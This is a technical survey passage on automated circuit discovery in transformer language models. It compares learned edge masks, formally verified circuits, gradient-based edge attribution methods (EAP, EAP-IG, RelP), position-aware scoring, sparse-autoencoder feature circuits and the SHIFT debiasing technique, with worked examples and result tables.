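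The method updates θ using only the prompts on which the gate was partly open. The gate's values on these prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average slope of the loss across them equals the change in loss when the gate goes from closed to open. If closing an edge gives a loss of 0.9 and opening it gives 0.1, the average slope is −0.8, however the loss curves in between. The other gates also open and close at random during training, so training measures head A's value both with and without head B, whereas ACDC measures it only once.

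On the indirect object task, the method found a circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220. That is 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence. The method also beat gates of the type used in Edge Pruning on both this task and Greater-Than, although Li and Janson tested their own version of those gates, not Edge Pruning itself.

Learned masks also work with optimal ablation. The best trained constants depend on which edges are in the circuit, so ACDC would have to retrain them for every candidate. Uniform gradient sampling trains the gates and constants together. Mueller and colleagues avoid the retraining by training a constant for each component before the search.

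Optimal ablation also makes the manual indirect object circuit look much better. Under the other ablations that Li and Janson tried, learned circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less loss than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best learned circuit of the same size had only 29% less. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuit had captured the important parts, and that the other ablations raised its loss by feeding it misleading values. The trained constants may also make up for some of what the manual circuit lacks.

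### Newer masks and formal guarantees

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept the learned mask but changed which parts of the model it covers. DiscoGP (Yu et al., 2025) learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes DiscoGP's reported performance as the best so far, and finds that optimisation-based methods generally beat heuristic ones. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to audio models.

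Other methods return to masking nodes, which are far fewer than edges. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learns masks at several levels at once, from blocks to single neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses node masks on models whose weights are mostly zero, and reports much smaller circuits than a gradient-based ranking gives. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead learns edge masks, together with ablation constants, as the first stage in translating a transformer into a readable program. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines edge pruning with faster gradient-based scores.

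All of these methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so a slightly different input could still break it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. In a second version, the verifier also checks the whole range of replacement activations that inputs in a chosen region could produce, so the result no longer depends on one particular ablation value.

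The verified search deletes components one at a time, like ACDC, but only if the whole remaining circuit passes the test, so small errors can't accumulate. In experiments on small image-recognition networks, a search that tested sampled inputs took 0.23 seconds on one set of colour photographs and found circuits averaging 16 components. Only 46.5% of these circuits stayed faithful for all small changes to the input. The verified search took about 50 minutes, and its circuits averaged 19 components and all stayed faithful. On three other image datasets, between 9.5% and 27.6% of the circuits from the sampled search stayed faithful.

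Hadad and colleagues also clarify what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Their example has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both output x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ each output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and v₆ always outputs 0. The model outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the model always outputs x₂.

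| Type of minimal circuit | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit contains two useless components, v₂ and v₃. Removing only one breaks the circuit because nothing then cancels the other, but removing both is harmless. A search that tests one deletion at a time cannot find this smaller circuit.

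With an ordinary faithfulness test, a single pass of the greedy search is guaranteed only to encounter a quasi-minimal circuit at some point. Repeating the passes until no edge can be deleted gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of edges, reaching about a billion for GPT-2 small. A binary search needs only about 15 tests on the same graph, but it guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

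One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness tests don't guarantee this. In the example, v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂, and in a language model, adding a head that opposes the right answer could also make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds when the verifier checks changes to both the inputs and the replacement activations, under certain conditions on their ranges. They acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, so no such guarantee yet covers the circuits found in GPT-2 small or CodeLlama-13B.

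## Scoring every edge with gradients

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests, and Edge Pruning takes thousands of training steps. Ranking edges with gradients takes much less compute. A gradient measures how fast the metric changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass computes it for every component. A researcher can then estimate what patching each edge would do without patching any of them. In GPT-2 small this takes a few seconds. Some of the estimates are badly wrong, but later methods are designed to correct them with little extra computation.

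### Attribution patching

Suppose an edge carries the activation e on the original prompt and e′ on the counterfactual prompt. Activation patching replaces e with e′, runs the model and measures the metric m. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the result without that run:

m(patched) ≈ m(original) + (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats m as a straight line with the slope it has at e. Activations are vectors, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the patch would change two entries by −2 and 1, and the slopes of m for them are 0.5 and 0.3, the estimated change in m is −1 + 0.3 = −0.7.

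Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this estimate to every edge in the model and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). The score for the edge from sender u to receiver v is:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of the metric at the receiver's input. That gradient is the same for every sender because the receiver's input is the sum of the senders' contributions, so a small increase in one contribution affects the metric exactly as much as the same increase in the total.

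The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save the outputs again.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric, which gives the gradient at every component's input.
4. For each edge, multiply the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 receiving inputs, counting each head's query, key and value separately. All the scores come from multiplying these saved vectors, so two forward passes and one backward pass replace 32,491 patched runs. Researchers average the scores over many pairs of prompts. With logit difference as the metric, a negative score means that the edge supports the right answer, because patching it should lower the metric, and a positive score means that the edge opposes it. EAP ranks edges by absolute score, so both kinds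 can enter the circuit.

### EAP against ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on the indirect object, Greater-Than and Python documentation tasks, treating the manual circuits as correct. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. This was surprising because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out.

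The approximation was also poor. On the Python task, where the model was small enough for the team to patch every edge, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. The team examined some of the worst errors, all of which involved edges from the embeddings. As the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, the metric rose quickly and then levelled off, so a straight line drawn from the starting point overshot.

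A ROC curve depends only on how a method ranks the edges, so a method can do well on it while getting the size of every effect wrong. On the Python task, EAP followed by ACDC on the remaining edges recovered the manual circuit better than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend using the methods in that order.

### When the gradient is zero

The opposite error, a score of zero for an edge that matters, is easy to produce. Take a metric that depends on one activation x:

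m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the metric rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. If x is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the metric is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and the attribution score are both 0.

Integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which inputs matter to a network, averages the gradient over the whole path between the two values. In this example the slope is 1 on the half of the path below x = 1 and 0 on the other half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true effect. In practice, researchers measure the slope at a few points:

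| x | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of these five slopes is 0.4, which gives an estimate of 0.8. More steps bring the estimate closer to 1.

KL divergence has the same problem on every edge. Before any patch, the divergence from the original model is 0, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also 0. EAP therefore can't use the metric that worked best for ACDC, but a method that also measures gradients away from the original prompt can.

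### Interpolating inputs or activations

Hanna and colleagues combined the two ideas in EAP-IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompts in five proportions, from one-fifth original to fully original. They run the model forwards and backwards on each blend, average the gradients at each receiver's input, and use that average in the EAP formula. This takes about five times as long as EAP, regardless of the model's depth. Three blends would have been enough on the tasks they checked, but two gave an unfaithful circuit for Greater-Than.

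*Sparse Feature Circuits* interpolates activations instead of inputs. It keeps the original prompt and sets a component's output to a series of blends between its two values. Components that run in parallel, such as the heads in one layer, can share a run, but components in different layers can't, because changing an earlier one would change the input to later ones. At the level of heads and MLPs, GPT-2 small has 25 groups that need separate runs: the embeddings, 12 attention blocks and 12 MLPs. Five steps per group would take 125 forward and backward passes, compared with five for EAP-IG, and the number of groups grows with the model's depth.

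The slower version is better justified in theory because, with enough steps, the scores of the nodes in a group add up to the true effect of patching the whole group. Adding steps to EAP-IG does not make its scores converge on the effects of patching, because blending the inputs changes every activation at once, whereas a patch changes one edge. But Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions gave roughly equally faithful circuits.

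They also tried averaging only the gradients on the two unblended prompts. EAP-IG clearly beat this shortcut on just one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement. The shortcut happens to give the right answer in the example above because the bend in the metric is halfway along the path. If the original value of x were 4, the average slope at the two ends would still be 0.5, and the estimate would be 2 instead of the correct 1.

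EAP-IG's circuits for GPT-2 small were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks when both methods used the task's own metric. EAP-IG's faithfulness was about 0.1 higher for small circuits on Greater-Than, and at least 0.2 higher on naming the country for a given capital. On the indirect object task, the faithfulness of circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. The comparison used circuits of up to 2,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues found a similar advantage over EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, where measuring the circuits' faithfulness took longer than finding them.

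It is not entirely clear why EAP-IG works. Its scores correlate better with real patching effects than EAP's do, but its ranking of all the edges is less accurate. Its advantage appears to be in the top 50 or so edges, where mistakes matter most.

### RelP

To avoid the extra runs, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change what the backward pass computes. RelP, short for relevance patching, still multiplies the change in a component's activation by a coefficient, but the coefficient is no longer the ordinary gradient. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The forward pass stays the same. During the backward pass, the method treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants, frozen at their values on the original prompt:

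| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream | Freeze the number it divides by |
| GELU or SiLU, which multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x | Freeze the factor |
| Attention | Freeze the attention pattern (optional) |
| A gate, which multiplies two activations | Give each activation half of its gradient |

GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, and replacing ReLU with GELU in the earlier example shows how freezing can help. Patching x from 2 to 0 still lowers the metric by 1. At x = 2, the GELU curve slopes slightly in the wrong direction, so the ordinary gradient predicts an increase of 0.17. With the factor frozen, the prediction is a decrease of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign. Freezing doesn't help with ReLU, because the frozen factor is 0, which makes the score 0.

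The half rule prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies 3 by 2, its output is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12, twice the output. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. The frozen terms also help keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer. This conservation stops scores from growing or disappearing through a deep model, but it doesn't guarantee that each component gets the right share.

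Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 indirect object prompts with the names swapped. The table gives the correlation between estimated and real patching effects, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it. The scores are for nodes rather than edges.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
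| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP improves on attribution patching by a very large margin for MLPs in the GPT-2 models. It adds little for attention in several models, where attribution patching was already accurate. Its correlations with patching are still only moderate for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it may not approximate patching well in bigger models. These tests did not freeze the attention patterns, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* freezes them and applies RelP to single neurons.

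RelP needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients used ten in the same study. The two methods found similarly faithful circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with SAE features as nodes. However, RelP requires researchers to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

### Why overlap is not enough

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered the edges of manual circuits. Hanna and colleagues tested whether circuits that overlap with the manual ones also reproduce the model's behaviour. For the indirect object task, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the manual circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%.

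Overlap counts every node or edge equally, but a few, such as the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, can matter far more than the rest. On subject-verb agreement, EAP scored this edge too low, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the circuit from real patching scores than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. The manual indirect object circuit leaves out all the MLPs, so measuring overlap with it can't show that such an edge is missing.

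The same problem arises when researchers compare circuits for different tasks to see whether the model reuses a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues measured node overlap as the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.58 between the circuits for the capital-to-country task and a category-naming task (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't show this difference, which probably arises because the category circuit is much larger.

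Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlated strongly, at 0.86 for nodes. Overlap is therefore informative only when it is very high or very low. High faithfulness also doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. Hanna and colleagues suspected that their best circuit for the category task had missed heads that push the model away from the right answer, even though it was more faithful than the circuits from real patching scores.

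### From scores to a connected circuit

Keeping the highest-scoring edges does not necessarily produce a circuit, because the edges may not join up. Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and its edges have these absolute scores:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| Input → B | 0.6 |
| A → logits | 0.5 |
| Input → A | 0.3 |
| B → logits | 0.1 |
| Input → logits | 0.05 |

The top two edges are input → B and A → logits. Head B then has no route to the output, and head A gets nothing from the original prompt. Pruning both edges leaves an empty circuit. This happened to EAP on subject-verb agreement, where pruning removed every edge from its circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

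Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search that starts from the logits. At each step, it considers only the edges that lead into a node already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with its sender if that node is not yet included. In the example, the search adds A → logits and then input → A, which gives a complete path with the same number of edges. Every node added this way can reach the output, but some may not be connected to the input, so a final step removes those. The search does not always find the connected subgraph with the highest total score, and Hanna and colleagues think that finding it exactly is probably too hard.

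### Scores that miss interactions

All of these methods score an edge while the rest of the model runs normally, so even perfect estimates would miss some interactions. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, patching one alone does nothing, so both should score 0. A circuit chosen by ranking scores may then leave out both, whereas ACDC keeps one. If the answer instead requires both heads, patching one alone lowers the logit difference as much as patching both. If that drop is 3.5, their scores add up to 7, twice the combined effect.

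*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* addresses this by using EAP only for a rough first selection. A very low threshold removes the edges that seem least important and keeps weak ones that may matter in combination. Edge Pruning then trains gates on the remaining edges, starting from values based on their EAP scores. Because the gates train together, an edge's value can depend on which other gates are open.

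The comparison below used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with 200 training examples and one H100. Each circuit leaves out about 94% of the edges. The study describes accuracy as a comparison with the manual circuit and reports no KL divergence for EAP.

| Method | Time | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 seconds | 0.698 | 3.13 | – |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 seconds | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 |
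| Hybrid | 1,579 seconds | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and gave nearly the same results. It was still about 400 times slower than EAP, so it is mainly useful where one would otherwise run Edge Pruning on the whole model. It also kept all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP dropped from its small circuit. According to the study, EAP dropped them because they work in combination with other heads. That may be only part of the reason, since Zhang and Nanda found three of the four by patching heads one at a time. Errors in the gradient estimates could also explain the low scores.

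The hybrid still can't recover an edge that the first selection removed, so it could lose both of two edges that back each other up perfectly. The results cover only one task and one small model, so it is unclear how low the threshold needs to be for others. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) is a more recent attempt to build interactions into circuit discovery itself.

### Keeping token positions apart

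The scores so far treat each edge as a single unit across the whole prompt, unlike the manual indirect object circuit, which distinguishes token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extends EAP to score each edge separately at each token position.

Adding an edge's scores over positions causes two kinds of error. If an edge scores 3 at one position and −3 at another, the scores cancel to 0, although the edge matters at both. An edge that scores 0.4 at each of ten positions gets a total of 4 and ranks above one that scores 3 at a single crucial position. Haklay and colleagues measured both effects on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the data. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of their total, changed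 17.5%, compared with 3.6%.

A graph with positions also needs edges between them, because attention moves information from one token to another. EAP's formula only works when sender and receiver are at the same position. To score an attention edge, Haklay and colleagues replace one query, key or value vector with its counterfactual version, recalculate the head's output, and multiply the change in output by the metric's gradient. This method calculates the change in the attention pattern exactly and uses a linear approximation only for what happens after the head.

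Prompts of different lengths need another step, since the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the event ("war" or "Black Plague") in a Greater-Than sentence. They add up the scores within each span and average them over prompts. A language model can write and apply the labels. When the team also gave the language model information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written labels. The spans have to appear in the same order in every prompt, so the team had to separate indirect object sentences that begin "Mary and John" from those that begin "John and Mary".

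The finer graph averages about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, 18 times as many as the graph without positions, and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. Testing these one at a time would be very slow, but gradients make it practical to score them all. Haklay and colleagues measured how often a circuit predicted the same next token as the full model, and circuits with positions reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits without them. Part of the difference comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit without positions has to include each edge at every position. The smaller circuits are still more informative, since they show where in the sentence each step takes place.

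## Building circuits from sparse autoencoder features

A circuit made of heads shows where a model moves information, but researchers need further experiments to learn what the information is. Wang and colleagues, for example, needed several to establish that the S-inhibition heads pass on a position as well as a name. If the nodes are SAE features, each one has a candidate meaning, such as "the subject is plural", so the circuit can also show what information the model uses.

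The drawback is a much larger graph. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Samuel Marks and colleagues worked with about 620,000 features in Pythia-70M, which has only six layers, even before counting each token position separately. Patching the features one at a time would take far too long, so the method depends on gradient-based scores.

### From activations to a graph of features

The first step is to get an SAE for each part of the model. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained one on the embeddings and three in each layer, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each SAE learned 32,768 features from about 2 billion tokens of text. For Gemma-2-2B, they used 78 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public set, with 16,384 features each. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, but the same ones can be reused for any number of circuits.

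Each SAE splits an activation x into features and a remainder:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error. If x is (5, 2) and the features and constant add up to (4.6, 1.5), the error is (0.4, 0.5). The method adds this error back to keep the model's output exactly the same, and treats it as a node. An error node is not interpretable, but its score measures how much of the behaviour the features fail to explain.

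The method holds the error constant when it computes the features' gradients. The error equals x minus the reconstruction, so if it could vary, it would cancel any change a feature made to the reconstruction. x would then stay the same, and every feature would have a gradient of zero.

The next step is to score each node by its effect on the metric. Suppose the original prompt is "The teacher", the counterfactual is "The teachers", and the metric is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature for plural nouns might have an activation of 0 on the first prompt and 5 on the second. If the metric rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the feature's score is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. A feature that responds equally to "The" in both prompts scores 0. A single gradient underestimated the effects of nodes in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so the team used integrated gradients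 with ten steps.

The researcher then sets a threshold and keeps every node whose average score is larger in absolute value. Edges between the remaining nodes get scores in a similar way:

score(u → d) = (change in u) × (change in d per unit of u) × (change in m per unit of d)

The middle term measures only u's direct effect on d, because the method holds all the nodes between them constant. Let u be the plural-noun feature and d a feature that promotes plural verbs. If d rises by 0.4 for each unit of u, and the metric rises by 0.5 for each unit of d, the edge scores 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. The other 0.5 of the plural-noun feature's total score of 1.5 must come from its effects through other paths. A second threshold removes weak edges, and in the subject-verb agreement circuits described below, it was about a tenth of the threshold for nodes.

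If all the prompts follow one template, the method treats the same feature at two token positions as two nodes. For ordinary text, it sums a feature's scores over positions before averaging over prompts, so scores of opposite sign can cancel, an effect that Haklay and colleagues measured. When there is no counterfactual prompt, the method estimates the effect of setting each node to zero.

### Four tests of subject-verb agreement

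Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of sentence in which the verb must agree with its subject. The counterfactual changes only whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Test | Original prompt and verb | Counterfactual prompt and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
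| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

The last two are harder because another noun stands between the subject and the verb. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would write "the secretary near the cars have".

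Averaged over the four tests, feature circuits reached a faithfulness above 0.5 with about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits needed roughly 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to reach the same level. The study uses "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector. Ablating only a few of the feature circuit's nodes removed the behaviour entirely, even with every error node left in place.

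These node counts make the circuits look smaller than they are, because a feature is a single number but an error node in Pythia-70M can hold a vector of 512 numbers. The researchers therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes did severe damage and lowered the highest faithfulness that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The researchers also evaluated only the last two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. The scores therefore don't cover the part of the circuit that first recognises the subject.

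To see whether people could read the circuits, the team raised the threshold until the circuits were small enough to label by hand. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, this left 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. The two circuits work similarly. On a sentence such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", some features detect that "girls" is plural, and others detect where the relative clause begins and ends. Attention then moves the subject's number to the end of the clause, where other features promote "have" over "has". Gemma-2-2B also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase but switch off on a singular noun inside it.

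The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared over 85% of their features, so the models seem to handle the two structures similarly. This would have been hard to establish from a list of attention heads. But the labelled circuits each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour. A lower threshold would account for more of it but leave many more nodes to interpret.

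The labels also depend on human judgement. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave random neurons an average interpretability score of 33, random features 53, and features from the agreement circuit 62. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they may not be typical. They also tended to label features by topic and overlook grammar, which is a problem when the behaviour being studied involves grammar.

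### Editing a classifier with SHIFT

If people can understand a circuit's nodes, they can decide which ones the model should not use. Marks and colleagues call this technique SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) and tested it on a classifier that predicts from a short biography whether a person is a professor or a nurse. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could classify every training example correctly by detecting gender.

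The researchers found a feature circuit for the classifier, inspected each feature and ablated those they judged irrelevant to the profession. They ablated 55 of 67 features in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. One ablated feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept features such as one that responded to "nurse" and "RN". As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

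The table shows accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of these four with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
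|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

After retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, although it used no labels that separated gender from profession. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. In Pythia-70M, ablating the features that humans chose matched the profession accuracy of ablating features selected automatically with the balanced data.

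These are strong results, but the task may be too easy to show that SHIFT needs a circuit. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, locates the 55 ablated features in Pythia-70M. Ten belong to the SAE on the embeddings, so they mostly reflect single words. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for ablating only the other 45. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies, which requires no SAE, worked better, with 93.7% and 89.2% for a classifier on an earlier layer.

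The reply does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting words works only if the researcher already suspects gender, whereas SHIFT could in principle reveal a shortcut nobody expected. But the experiment doesn't show that SHIFT can remove a concept the model computes from many words, such as whether an answer is correct or merely pleasing. According to the reply, later studies had promising results on harder datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings.

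### Thousands of circuits without chosen tasks

All the tasks so far began with a behaviour that a researcher had noticed. Marks and colleagues also built a pipeline that starts from a large collection of text and finds behaviours on its own:

1. Collect places where Pythia-70M predicts the next token correctly and with high confidence. Leave out places where the last two tokens have already appeared together, because simple copying would dominate the sample.
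2. Represent each prediction by a vector that reflects what happened inside the model, such as its activations or the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
3. Group predictions with similar vectors into clusters.
4. Find a feature circuit for each cluster, using the zero-ablation version of the method and the log probability of the correct token.

The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, and some showed that the model used more than one mechanism within a cluster. In one cluster, the model predicts the next item in a numbered list, such as "Step 4" after "Step 3". Some features in the circuit increment many kinds of numbers and letters. Others respond to a specific pattern, such as a repeated word followed by "3", and feed features that turn the 3 into a 4. In another cluster, the model predicts "to". One set of features responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as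 in "they were excited to", and another responds to an object that comes before "to", as in "they asked us to".

These examples are encouraging, but people have labelled only a few of the circuits. The team says evaluating the clusters and their circuits is an open problem. The pipeline therefore automates the search for circuits, but most of the interpretation remains to be done.

### A cheaper use of SAEs

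In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) use an SAE to find which attention heads belong to a circuit, without treating the SAE's features as nodes. The method needs a few positive examples, where the model has to use the circuit, and a few negative ones, where similar text has no right answer. For indirect object identification, a negative example replaces the repeated name with a third name.

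They train one small SAE on the outputs of all the heads, using only ten examples and 200 features. For each head and example, they then keep only the number of the most active feature, called a code. A head that behaves differently on positive examples should produce codes that never appear on negative ones:

score = (codes found only on positive examples) / (all codes the head produces)

If a head produces codes 7, 12 and 40 on the positive examples and 7 and 9 on the negative ones, two of its four codes occur only on the positive examples, so its score is 0.5. Heads that score above a threshold enter the circuit. A second version scores pairs of heads by counting combinations of codes that occur only on positive examples.

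The whole process takes less than 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and less than a minute for GPT-2 XL, and it needs no ablation, gradients or output metric. On the three language tasks that Conmy and colleagues used, it recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC in every comparison except the edges of the Python documentation circuit. However, ACDC's scores are averages over two metrics, one of which probably lowers them.

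For indirect object identification, O'Neill and Bui found a circuit of 40 heads with a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model. They chose the threshold by comparing the resulting circuit with the manual one. This would be impossible on a new task with no manual circuit, although the best threshold was similar on the Greater-Than task.

The method takes far less compute than building a feature circuit because the question is narrower. It identifies a set of heads, ignores the MLPs, and uses codes that may have no clear meaning. It detects that a head responds differently to the two kinds of prompt, which doesn't prove that the head affects the answer. Each new task needs new examples and a new SAE, whereas the large SAEs for Pythia-70M worked for grammar, biographies and thousands of automatically found behaviours.

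### Reconstruction error

The SAEs for Pythia-70M captured 83% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but losing the rest matters more than it may appear. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for an MLP output and 0.01 to 0.05 for an attention output. This fits the finding that circuits degrade most when the residual stream's error nodes are removed. O'Neill and Bui also cite evidence that SAE errors are "pathological" and accept that circuit discovery may have to include them.

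If an error node has a high score, researchers know that the model used something at that point, but not what it was. An early version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* reported that better SAEs left a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes, and suggested using this share to measure an SAE's quality. The team also could not interpret certain features in Gemma-2-2B that respond mainly to the marker that opens every text and can strongly affect the output. It therefore did not label them or ablate them in SHIFT.

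### Splitting and absorption

An SAE's features need not match the units that the model uses. In feature splitting, a larger SAE learns several narrow features in place of one general feature. Suppose a plural-noun feature scores 0.3 on every prompt, and the circuit includes only features with an average score above 0.1. A larger SAE trained on the same model might instead learn separate features for plural people, animals, tools and places. If each scores 0.3 on a quarter of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.075, so all four drop out of the circuit, which no longer shows that the model detects plurals.

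Feature absorption causes a general feature to miss some of the inputs it should activate on. For example, a dictionary might contain one feature for plural nouns and another for the word "children". Since SAE training favours using few features, the "children" feature can absorb the plural direction for that word, and the plural feature then doesn't activate on it. Someone reading the circuit might conclude that the model fails to recognise "children" as plural. The label "plural noun" would also be slightly wrong, which is hard to notice from the examples that activate the feature most.

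The units can also change from layer to layer. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) traces a path in which a feature in layer 10 responds to several words ending in "-self", while the connected feature in layer 11 responds only to "himself". This narrowing could be a real step in the model's computation or a result of how each SAE divided up the words, and we can't tell which from the path alone.

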